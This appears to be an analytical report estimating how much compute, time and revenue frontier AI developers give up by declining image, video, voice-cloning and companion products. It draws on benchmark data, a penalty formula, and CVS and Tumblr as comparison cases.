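Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) is the best-known evidence for this view. The researchers gave the company's video generator, Veo 3, instructions for visual tasks such as solving a maze, and judged the eight-second clips it produced. The model had no special training or examples for these tasks, which is what "zero-shot" means. The researchers argue that video models could become general tools for vision, as language models did for text.

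In the experiment, a language model rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and the researchers acknowledge that for some tasks the solution probably comes from this language model. They treated the two models as one system, so the results can't always show which one did the reasoning.

Even a video model that reasons well doesn't necessarily improve a chatbot. The paper tests only the clips Veo generates, so it doesn't show whether training on video makes a language model better at physics or anything else. Li and colleagues' results with still pictures give some reason to doubt that knowledge learned from video would transfer easily. A clip can also look convincing while getting an object's weight or grip slightly wrong, which matters much more for controlling a robot than for making a film.

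Skipping video seems most likely to hurt a model's usefulness in robotics. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI kept the Sora team working on world simulation "to advance robotics", so the company evidently valued this research even without the consumer product. A developer can therefore close a video app and still use video to improve its models, although it loses whatever it could have learned from the app's users.

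Anthropic has made some progress on spatial work without a video generator. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improved vision and "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that on 10 November, before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Fable 5.2 led a test of building interactive 3D scenes, 67 points ahead of another Claude model. Building a scene requires a good sense of space, but much less knowledge of friction and force than handling real objects.

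### Speech

A developer that already sells preset voices doesn't make its model less capable by refusing to sell voice cloning, because both come from the same speech model.

Leaving speech generation to a supplier, as Anthropic does, could reduce a model's capability a little more than leaving out image generation, because a model that works from transcripts doesn't learn tone and timing. But a model could learn to recognise an upset caller by listening, without producing speech. The experiments with images can't show how much learning to speak would add.

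### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Anthropic has not fallen behind, as it should have by now if making images or video greatly improved a model's general ability. Its Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places both models at the top of the index. Google, which sells image, video and speech generation, made neither.

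The index combines scores from dozens of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the statistical method, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty on a single scale. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One number can summarise so many tests because models that do well on one usually do well on others. Across 17 tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the models identically.

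Epoch AI describes the index as a measure of language model capability. The most influential tests cover science, maths and programming. Some others require a model to understand pictures or videos, but none of the influential ones requires it to generate images or speech. Claude therefore loses no points for lacking an image generator. This makes the index suitable for detecting capability transfer, though it doesn't measure how many things a product can do.

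A high score also doesn't guarantee good work in an office. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The order of the top two models depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design.

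Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns left over after accounting for general ability. It found that Claude models from 2024 and 2025 were relatively good at working independently on computers and relatively bad at vision and advanced maths. This is at most weak evidence that leaving out image generation makes a model less capable, because the pattern was only borderline significant and a missing image generator would not easily explain the trouble with maths. Epoch AI attributes the pattern to Anthropic's focus on coding.

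Later results fit that explanation. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found in May that the gap in maths might be narrowing, as two recent Claude models had maths scores within a point of their overall scores. Anthropic had not added an image generator in the meantime. In June, Anthropic listed vision among Fable 5's strengths, though that is the company's own assessment.

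Nobody can observe how Fable 5.2 would have scored if Anthropic had also trained it to generate images. Anthropic may have lost a few points by leaving this out and made them up with better data or more work on coding. The index's two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, were released about 14 months apart and score about 20 points apart. At that pace, a loss of three points would equal about two months of progress.

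## How much compute and time does a declined product cost?

Declining an image, video, voice or companion product probably sets back a frontier developer's compute by a few weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. Giving up a main product, such as Anthropic's usage-based sales to businesses, could set it back eight months or more.

The estimate converts the profit that a developer gives up into a share of the compute budget, and then converts that share into time.

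### From lost profit to lost time

The first step gives the net loss, N, in dollars a year:

N = π − ρK − D

- π (pi) is the yearly profit the product would have made, after paying for its own chips, staff and other costs.
- K is what the developer would have spent each year on compute for the product.
- ρ (rho) is the profit that a dollar of this compute earns in its next-best use. It is zero if chips are freely available, because the product then takes nothing away from other work.
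- D is the legal and reputational loss that the developer can expect to avoid each year. For example, a 5 percent yearly chance of losing $2 billion makes D $100 million.

The second step gives f, the share of its compute budget that the developer loses:

f = σN/B

B is the yearly compute budget, and σ (sigma) is the compute spending gained per dollar of profit. If the developer spends all its profit on compute and raises no other money, σ is 1. It is higher if profit attracts investors or lenders, and lower if the developer saves the money.

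The third step gives the delay, t, in years:

t = −ln(1 − f)/ln(a)

Here a is the factor by which the developer's compute grows each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. After losing a share f, the developer has 1 − f of the compute it would have had. Its compute multiplies by a^t over t years, so it makes up the difference when (1 − f) × a^t = 1. Solving this for t gives the formula.

In an invented example, N = $0.5 billion, B = $40 billion, σ = 1 and a = 3. The developer loses 1.25 percent of its compute budget, which delays it by 0.0114 years, or about four days. The delay is short because a company that triples its compute every year adds 1.25 percent in about four days. Even losing half its budget would delay it by about 7.6 months.

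The formula spreads the loss over the whole compute budget, but a developer might protect the compute that serves its customers and cut only research. If research used half the compute, it would lose 2.5 percent of that half, a delay of about eight days.

### Compute budgets and growth

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In 2023 it spent $433 million. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, Greg Brockman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026).

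A fixed loss matters less as budgets grow. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure commitments fall due within 12 months. The hypothetical loss of $0.5 billion would equal between two and three days of spending at that rate.

According to You's estimates, compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve, so compute has grown faster than spending.

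Growth will probably slow. OpenAI told investors it was planning for 30 gigawatts by 2030 (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). It had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so the plan implies growth of about 1.7 times a year. 22V Research (2026) expects Anthropic to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade, or 1.7 to 2 times a year.

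OpenAI's spending target implies even slower growth. Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026) reports a target of roughly $600 billion through 2030. If that includes the $50 billion for 2026, spending would grow by only about 45 percent a year. Compute would grow faster than spending because chips are improving, so doubling every year is a reasonable slow case. At that rate, the invented loss amounts to a delay of almost seven days.

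The supply of chips also limits growth. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so a developer that grows fourfold a year must keep taking a larger share of it. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year.

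The growth rate also depends on what one counts. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the amount of agent work the world's chips could do grew far faster than their raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times.

### How much compute a dollar of profit buys

In the short run, σ may be close to zero for Anthropic. By Sacra's figures, it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to pay for more than three years of compute at its current rate. It has also ordered much of its compute in advance, so lost revenue would reduce its profit margin before its chip supply, a pressure Kahn describes. Another $0.5 billion of profit would probably not have changed how many chips it used in 2026.

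Over several years, σ could exceed 1. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders paid for chips and data centres because Anthropic promised future payments, and Broadcom and Google agreed to cover part of the losses if those payments stopped.

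If we spread all the debt over the five-year chip lease, it paid for about $10 billion of compute a year. PitchBook (2026) estimates Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44 percent. At that margin, $9 billion of revenue would produce about $4 billion of gross profit, so each dollar of gross profit supported about $2.50 of compute a year.

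The same calculation gives a higher figure for OpenAI, which expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 against about $35 billion of revenue. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had about a third of its revenue left in late 2025 after paying for the compute that served users. At that margin, each dollar of profit would support about $4.30 of compute, with outside money covering what the profit does not. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts the company's operating loss at $10.9 billion for the third quarter.

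These averages probably overstate what a side product adds. Investors were paying mainly for the expected growth of Claude and ChatGPT, and are unlikely to have withdrawn $4 for every dollar of profit forgone on voice cloning. Epoch AI also concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. A σ of 1 already errs in favor of the flywheel argument, and 4 is a high estimate.

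### When declining a product saves money

The net loss N is negative when π is less than ρK + D, so much depends on ρ, which Anthropic's accounts help to estimate.

Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third, according to Sacra. The expense includes training compute, so these ratios only roughly indicate how much revenue another dollar spent on serving customers would bring in.

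Suppose a product would make $0.5 billion in profit and use $0.5 billion of compute, with the other numbers as in the invented example. A developer that declines it loses four days if ρ is 0 and two days if ρ is 0.5. It loses no time if ρ is 1, and gains two days if ρ is 1.5. Raising σ to 4 makes these losses and gains about four times as large.

If a developer can rent replacement chips, the premium for renting at short notice sets a ceiling on ρ. If short-notice chips cost 50 percent more than chips under long contracts, replacing a dollar's worth costs an extra 50 cents, so ρ can't be above 0.5. Anthropic pays such a premium but has not published its size. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace this expensive compute with cheaper long-term capacity, which would lower the ceiling.

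Replacement chips are not always available. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand, and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. During a shortage, a developer loses less compute and time by declining a product. The shortage raises ρ, because other customers are waiting for the same chips, and lowers σ, because extra profit can't buy chips that nobody is selling.

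Even a developer with spare chips may be able to lease them to someone else, so ρ rarely falls to zero. SpaceX, for example, leases chips to Anthropic, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes.

Sora, which was losing about $365 million a year, had a negative N. If it used $365 million of compute a year and ρ was 0.5, N was about −$550 million. With OpenAI's $50 billion budget, threefold growth and a σ of 1, closing Sora brought the company's compute forward by almost four days.

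Legal risk could also cancel out the gain from a profitable product. Suppose OpenAI's adult mode had brought in $500 million a year, half of it profit, and used $100 million of compute. With ρ at 0.5, it would have been worth $200 million more than the next-best use of that compute. A 5 percent yearly chance of a $4 billion loss would have cancelled that gain, because the expected loss is also $200 million a year.

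### Low and high estimates

The two cases below use Anthropic's compute budget. The low case assumes a shortage of chips and fast growth, while the high case assumes plentiful chips, slow growth and investors who respond strongly to profit.

| Input | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $40 billion | $40 billion | Third-quarter spending at an annual rate |
| a | 4 | 2 | Anthropic's past growth; assumption based on plans to 2030 |
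| σ | 1 | 4 | Assumptions; the high value is close to OpenAI's average |
| ρ | 0.7 | 0 | Anthropic's third-quarter average; assumption |
| K as a share of revenue | Images 50%, video 80%, voice 20%, companions 40% | Has no effect when ρ is 0 | Assumptions |
| Other costs as a share of revenue | 20% | Included in the profit margin | Assumption |
| π as a share of revenue | What remains after compute and other costs | 60% | Assumptions |
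| D | $100 million for companions, 0 for the rest | 0 | Assumptions |

For image generation, the low revenue estimate is half of Midjourney's revenue, and the high estimate assumes one cent for every image made with OpenAI's tools. For video, the estimates are half of Kling's revenue and three times Kling's revenue. For voice, the low figure is the estimate for unrestricted voice cloning at OpenAI, and the high figure is all of ElevenLabs' revenue. For companions, the low figure is the estimate for Grok's Ani and Imagine, and the high figure is double the projected 2026 spending in companion apps. All of these figures assume that Anthropic could have earned the same amounts.

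| Product line | Low revenue | Low N | Low delay | High revenue | High N | High delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | $150 million | −$8 million | −1 hour | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | 67 days |
| Video | $85 million | −$48 million | −8 hours | $500 million | $300 million | 16 days |
| Voice cloning | $175 million | $81 million | 13 hours | $700 million | $420 million | 23 days |
| Companions and sexual content | $33 million | −$96 million | −15 hours | $400 million | $240 million | 13 days |
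| All four | $443 million | −$71 million | −11 hours | $3.6 billion | $2.2 billion | 128 days |

A negative delay means that the developer gets ahead by declining the product. The low case for voice cloning illustrates the calculation. Revenue is $175 million, and compute and other costs are $35 million each, which leaves a profit of $105 million. The same compute would earn about $24 million elsewhere, so N is about $81 million. That is 0.2 percent of the budget, or 13 hours of growth.

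Of the four products, only voice cloning causes any loss when declined in the low case, because it needs so little compute. Declining images causes the longest delay in the high case, but only because the assumed revenue is so large. Anthropic would have to match OpenAI's image volume to earn that much.

In the high case, declining all four products causes a serious delay of about four months, which is how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But the high case combines the worst value of every input, and the delay in compute probably overstates the delay in model quality, because a developer whose compute is four months behind can still use the latest training methods.

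### A side product and a main product

Sacra reports that usage-based sales, mostly to developers and businesses, brought in 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the third-quarter rate, these sales come to about $54 billion a year, or 77 times ElevenLabs' revenue. At the 44 percent margin PitchBook gives, they would produce a yearly profit of about $24 billion.

If Anthropic gave up these sales and found no other use for the chips, it would lose about 59 percent of its compute budget, assuming σ is 1. That would delay it by nearly eight months if its compute otherwise grew fourfold a year, or by more than 15 months if it otherwise doubled each year. The loss would be greater at first, because Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for chips it no longer needed.

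If σ were 4, the lost share would exceed 100 percent and the formula would no longer give a delay. Anthropic would have no money left for compute, so it could not catch up by waiting. A developer that depends heavily on investors (a high σ) can survive declining a side product but might not survive losing its main one.

Subscriptions, the other 21 percent of revenue, fall between the two. Losing them would delay Anthropic by about 45 days on the same assumptions, with fourfold growth. ChatGPT's advertising is closer in size to a side product. If 80 percent of its $2 billion in annual revenue were profit, giving it up would delay OpenAI by about 11 days at threefold growth.

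### A constant lag or a growing one

A developer that loses the same share of its compute every year stays the same number of days behind, as long as its compute grows as fast as it otherwise would have. If it is four days late in the first year, it is still four days late in the tenth. Voice cloning should roughly fit this pattern, since ElevenLabs' revenue has stayed at about 1.4 or 1.5 percent of OpenAI's.

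The lag grows if having less compute also slows the developer's other sales. Suppose each year's shortfall causes an additional shortfall h times as large the next year, through weaker models and lost customers. The total after many years is f(1 + h + h² + ...). If h is 0.5, the hypothetical loss of 1.25 percent levels off at 2.5 percent, or about eight days. If h is 1, the developer loses about four more days every year and is three weeks behind after five years. If h is above 1, the lag grows by more each year.

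OpenAI's compute and revenue grew at almost the same rate in Friar's figures, which could support a high h. The company also told investors that "scale is now a real differentiator", according to Kim.

Anthropic's history suggests a lower value. It had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but the two companies' revenue grew at about the same rate in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and Anthropic's rose by 47 percent to $17 billion. If a large gap in compute did not slow Anthropic's growth, a gap of 1 percent is unlikely to do so.

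A general slowdown in growth would lengthen the lag even if h were zero, because lost compute would take longer to recover. If a developer's compute grew by only 45 percent a year, the hypothetical loss would delay it by 12 days instead of four.

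## How far can these cases be trusted as evidence?

The cases are fairly good evidence that a frontier developer can decline a small side product at little cost. Companies have hardly ever chosen to decline a large one, so the cases are poor evidence about what that would cost. They also provide little evidence about how a company would behave if declining a product were expensive.

### The selection effect

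A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in revenue and six products it could sell. The table shows what declining each one would cost, as a share of revenue.

| Product | Penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Companions | 0.3% | Decline |
| Voice cloning | 0.5% | Decline |
| Video | 1.0% | Decline |
| Images | 1.5% | Decline |
| Office software | 20% | Sell |
| Coding tools | 50% | Sell |

The developer declines only products worth less than 2 percent of its revenue. An outsider who studies the four refusals finds an average penalty of 0.8 percent and may conclude that declining products costs little, but the average for all six products is about 12 percent. Because the developer never declines coding tools, the outsider would find 0.8 percent whether the penalty for declining them were 5 percent or 80 percent, and studying more refusals of the same kind wouldn't correct the estimate.

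Real companies have to guess what a product would earn, so they sometimes underestimate a valuable product and decline it. Google and Anthropic held back their first chatbots before anyone knew how much a chatbot could earn, and those delays probably cost more than any of the other decisions. This is consistent with the selection effect, which predicts the largest losses where companies are least able to foresee earnings.

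Developers also tend to abandon refusals that cost them a lot of money. Sam Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024, but OpenAI was selling ads by early 2026. A list of refusals still in force therefore leaves out some that became too expensive to keep. It may also leave out companies that declined something essential and fell too far behind to count as frontier developers.

### Few cases and no comparison

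Apart from the two early chatbot delays, none of the dozen or so decisions has visibly done its company serious harm. With so few cases, that is only limited reassurance. If each refusal had a 22 percent chance of causing a serious loss, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of twelve refusals caused one, so a risk that high can't be ruled out by the usual statistical standard.

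This calculation treats the decisions as independent, which they aren't. Anthropic made many of them, and OpenAI closed Sora and shelved adult mode in the same week as part of the same change of strategy. If the dozen decisions amount to only six independent ones, the risk could be as high as 39 percent.

Nobody can observe how a company would have done if it had sold the product it declined, and Anthropic's rapid growth makes the effect of declining especially hard to judge. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the company's run-rate revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion in late May 2026, which is growth of about 1.1 percent a day. If a refusal had made Anthropic 3 percent smaller, it would have reached each revenue milestone about three days late, and no outsider would have noticed the delay.

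The companies' stated motives also make it easy to mistake a decision to focus on other products for a sacrifice. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes a related criticism in its title. If that criticism is right, the selection effect applies to promises as well as products.

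### What success with coding may hide

Claude Code alone passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. A company with a product growing that fast can make mistakes elsewhere and still look well run. Anthropic's results show that it could afford to skip images and video, but a developer without such a product might not be able to.

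Some of the cost may also come later. PitchBook credits Claude Code with 54 percent of the business market for coding tools but calls Anthropic's dependence on it a "concentration risk". Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40 percent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. An early Anthropic investor told Axios that customers were becoming aware of how much they spend on Claude.

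A small side product would do little to protect a company from a slump. If Anthropic's usage-based sales fell by half, it would lose about $27 billion a year, and a voice business as large as ElevenLabs would replace less than 3 percent of that. Side products protect a company only if one of them can grow into a main product.

### Side products as bets

The best argument for breadth is that nobody knows what the next main product will be. Evans points out that it is still unclear how people will want to use AI, or what advantage OpenAI has over its rivals. In such a market, a side product is a cheap bet. Claude Code was not on sale at the start of 2025, and a company that judged products only by current revenue would have had no reason to build it.

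The penalty formula leaves out the chance that a declined product becomes a main one. To include it, we can add pE to the net loss, where p is the yearly chance of this happening and E is the extra value of having entered early. If p is 1 percent and E is $20 billion, pE is $200 million a year, about two and a half times the largest loss in the low case for Anthropic. If p is 0.1 percent, pE is only $20 million a year. Nobody knows p well enough to choose between these figures.

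E is smaller when a company can catch up later, as Greg Brockman says OpenAI did in coding. Business customers compare tools and switch when a better one appears. Consumers seem to stay with the first chatbot they get used to, so a late start costs a company more in the consumer market.

The usual reply to the case for offering many products is that they compete for scarce compute. Ten side products that each use 2 percent of a developer's chips take a fifth of the developer's chips away from the main product, which could be enough to lose the lead in that product. This argument applies much more to video than to voice cloning or erotica.

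Bets can also become very expensive. Evans puts Meta's spending on Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, at close to $100 billion, with no clear consumer demand for its headsets. Its smart glasses have found some buyers.

OpenAI's decision to drop robotics for GPT-3 offers some support to both sides. Concentrating on language models worked, but the company chose them from among several projects after seeing promising results. A developer could reasonably start many small projects and then cut most of them once one begins to work.

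Claude Code is also a weaker example of a lucky bet than it first appears, because coding had been Anthropic's main focus for years. The company is now making an even more concentrated bet. Mowshowitz says its core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If the plan succeeds, the lack of an image generator will hardly matter.

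### What a refusal reveals about restraint

Outsiders can't tell from a company's promises whether it would put safety ahead of profit, because a reckless company has good reason to make the same promises. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, treats this as a general problem of credibility, in which people find it hard to convey what they privately know when others can see that they might gain by lying.

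Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to keep its word. The price can be political, reputational or monetary. They describe four ways to send one:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as Anthropic's pledge to keep advertisements out of Claude.
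- *Sunk costs* are built in from the start, as when a developer pays for large testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall due over time, as when a developer agrees to continuing inspections.
- *Reducible costs* come early, but the sender can earn them back. A developer that invests in models people can interpret more easily may later sell more of them.

"Decoding Intentions" gives Anthropic's delay of Claude as an example of installment costs, because the company accepted the possible loss of future revenue. The paper argues that this made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious interest in praising a rival.

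However, the example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a signal's strength depends on how much the sender expected to lose by sending it. Anthropic may have given up the lead among consumers without deciding that safety was worth that loss.

A refusal is stronger evidence of restraint when it costs the developer more, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose half of all developers are restrained, meaning they would give up a lot of money for safety. If a refusal costs almost nothing, perhaps 90 percent of restrained developers make it, but so do 80 percent of the others, because they want to focus. Seeing a refusal then raises the chance that a developer is restrained from 50 to only 53 percent. If the refusal costs 15 percent of revenue, perhaps half of the restrained developers make it and 5 percent of the others, so seeing it raises the chance from 50 to 91 percent.

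By this standard, most of the refusals are weak evidence of restraint. OpenAI shelved an adult mode that some of its investors saw little to gain from, and Anthropic skipped an image generator that most of its business customers didn't need. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too. Slowing down alone would cost it far more than not offering an image generator.

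*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds the question of how easily a company can fake a signal. Anyone can check whether a developer sells an image generator, so that is hard to lie about, but the developer can easily misstate its reasons for not selling one.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is stronger evidence of restraint, because the company knew it might be labelled a supply-chain risk. The refusal also brought benefits. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* reports that uninstalls of OpenAI's app rose by nearly 300 percent after OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The refusal would be weaker evidence if Anthropic had counted on such a reaction, but it could hardly have been sure of one, and the threatened losses were much larger than anything it could expect to earn from new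 consumers.

### Cigarettes at CVS

Other industries offer better data. In 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 stores. Chain Store Age reports that the company expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales, $1.5 billion from tobacco and $500 million from other goods that smokers bought. PBS cites a calculation that this was 1.6 percent of revenue, so even this well-known refusal falls below the 2 percent limit in the invented example.

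CVS's sales of goods other than medicines fell 5 percent at comparable stores in 2015. The company estimated that ending tobacco sales lowered this figure by about 5.2 percentage points (Lorenzetti, 2016), so these sales would otherwise have been roughly flat.

Two marketing researchers, Ali Goli and Pradeep Chintagunta, measured more carefully how dropping cigarettes affects sales of other goods. People who come in for cigarettes often buy milk or batteries too, and they take those purchases elsewhere when a store stops selling cigarettes. INFORMS's *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021) puts the fall in sales of non-tobacco products at 4 percent. The Foster School of Business' *Unhealthy Sales* reports the same study's finding as a fall of up to 4 percent in total store sales, so 4 percent is best treated as a rough figure.

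The researchers also studied Massachusetts, where 160 towns and cities had banned tobacco sales in pharmacies by 2018. These bans largely avoid the selection effect, because local governments imposed them whether or not the stores could afford the loss. The data covered 317 stores, and bans affected 198 of them between 2008 and 2016.

In a simple comparison, stores under a ban sold about 15 percent more than the others, probably because Boston and other large places with large stores acted first. When the researchers compared each store with its own past and allowed for local and chain-wide trends, they found that a ban reduced sales of other goods by 2.5 percent (likely range about 0.3 to 4.6 percent). Simple comparisons between AI companies could easily be just as misleading, because AI companies differ in far more ways than two pharmacies do.

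Chicago Booth Review's *Should Drug Stores Be in the Tobacco Business?* reports that dropping tobacco also attracted more non-smoking households to the stores, and that a better reputation might benefit the business later. But Chintagunta concluded that the short-term gains did not seem to outweigh the losses. Keeping cigarettes didn't guarantee sales growth either. Fortune (2019) reported that non-pharmacy sales at comparable stores had fallen for four quarters in a row at Walgreens and Rite Aid, which still sold them.

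The CVS case suggests that an AI company that declines one product can also lose sales of its others. If the lack of an image generator cost Anthropic 4 percent of its subscription revenue, it would lose nearly $600 million a year, several times the $150 million in the low estimate for image sales. The effect is probably weaker for chatbots, because someone who makes a picture in ChatGPT can return to Claude in seconds, whereas a smoker who drives to another shop has a good reason to buy milk there. Cigarette sales were also shrinking, with Americans buying about 14 percent fewer in 2017 than in 2012, while sales of AI images and voices are growing.

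### Adult content on Tumblr

The social network Tumblr banned adult content on 17 December 2018. It had little choice, because Apple had removed its app from the App Store over child sexual abuse material, as Pilipets and Paasonen recount. Monthly visits fell 29 percent, from 521 million in December to 370 million in February, according to Statista.

That figure probably overstates the effect of the ban, partly because February has only 28 days. Visits per day fell by 21 percent. Tumblr was also shrinking before the ban, from 642 million visits in February 2018 (Techweez, 2019). If daily visits had kept falling at the pace of the previous ten months, the ban would account for a loss of about 16 percent. This estimate is also rough, since some people may have left in December, as soon as they heard about the ban.

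A loss of 16 percent would still be large for a ban on one kind of content. In *Pornography consumption in Social Media*, Coletto, Aiello and colleagues (2016) found that fewer than 1 percent of Tumblr's users produced pornography, but 22 percent of the users in their sample followed, liked or shared it. This helps explain the loss, and a developer that counted only the producers would have badly underestimated how many users a ban would affect.

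Tumblr's sale price is much less useful, because nobody can tell how much of the site's fall in value was due to the ban. Yahoo bought the site for $1.1 billion in 2013, and a later owner, Verizon, sold it in 2019 for less than $20 million. But *Tumblr, Once Yahoo's $1.1 Billion Baby, to Sell for Under $20 Million* (Morris, 2019) describes years of missed sales goals and staff departures, and Yahoo had already cut its valuation of the site by $230 million by early 2016.

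Tumblr's case is more relevant to closing a popular AI product than to never offering one, because Tumblr removed adult content that many of its users already came for. ChatGPT had no official adult mode, so shelving the plan for one was unlikely to drive away a similar share of its users.

### What would give a better estimate

A developer that sells an image tool could offer it to a random half of its new users and compare how many in each group subscribe and how long they stay. To detect a rise in the share of subscribers from 5 to 5.1 percent, it would need about 750,000 people in each group. ChatGPT once gained a million users in an hour, so a developer of that size could easily recruit that many. The experiment would capture the tool's effect on other products, which outsiders can't see, but it would miss any long-term benefit of entering the market early.

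Rules that differ from place to place could serve the same purpose as the bans in Massachusetts. For example, xAI excluded Illinois from its voice-cloning tool, so researchers could compare business there with business in neighbouring states, but only if the company published the figures or gave them access.

It would also help if developers reported revenue and compute for each product line, since company totals can't show what a single refusal cost.

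The most useful evidence would be companies' forecasts, made before they decided, of what a refusal would cost. An Anthropic executive's estimate that the ban on Chinese-controlled companies would cost hundreds of millions of dollars is a rare public example. With enough such forecasts, researchers could identify the refusals that companies expected to be expensive and check what happened next. They could then measure the cost of real sacrifices separately from that of dropping products a company never much wanted to sell.
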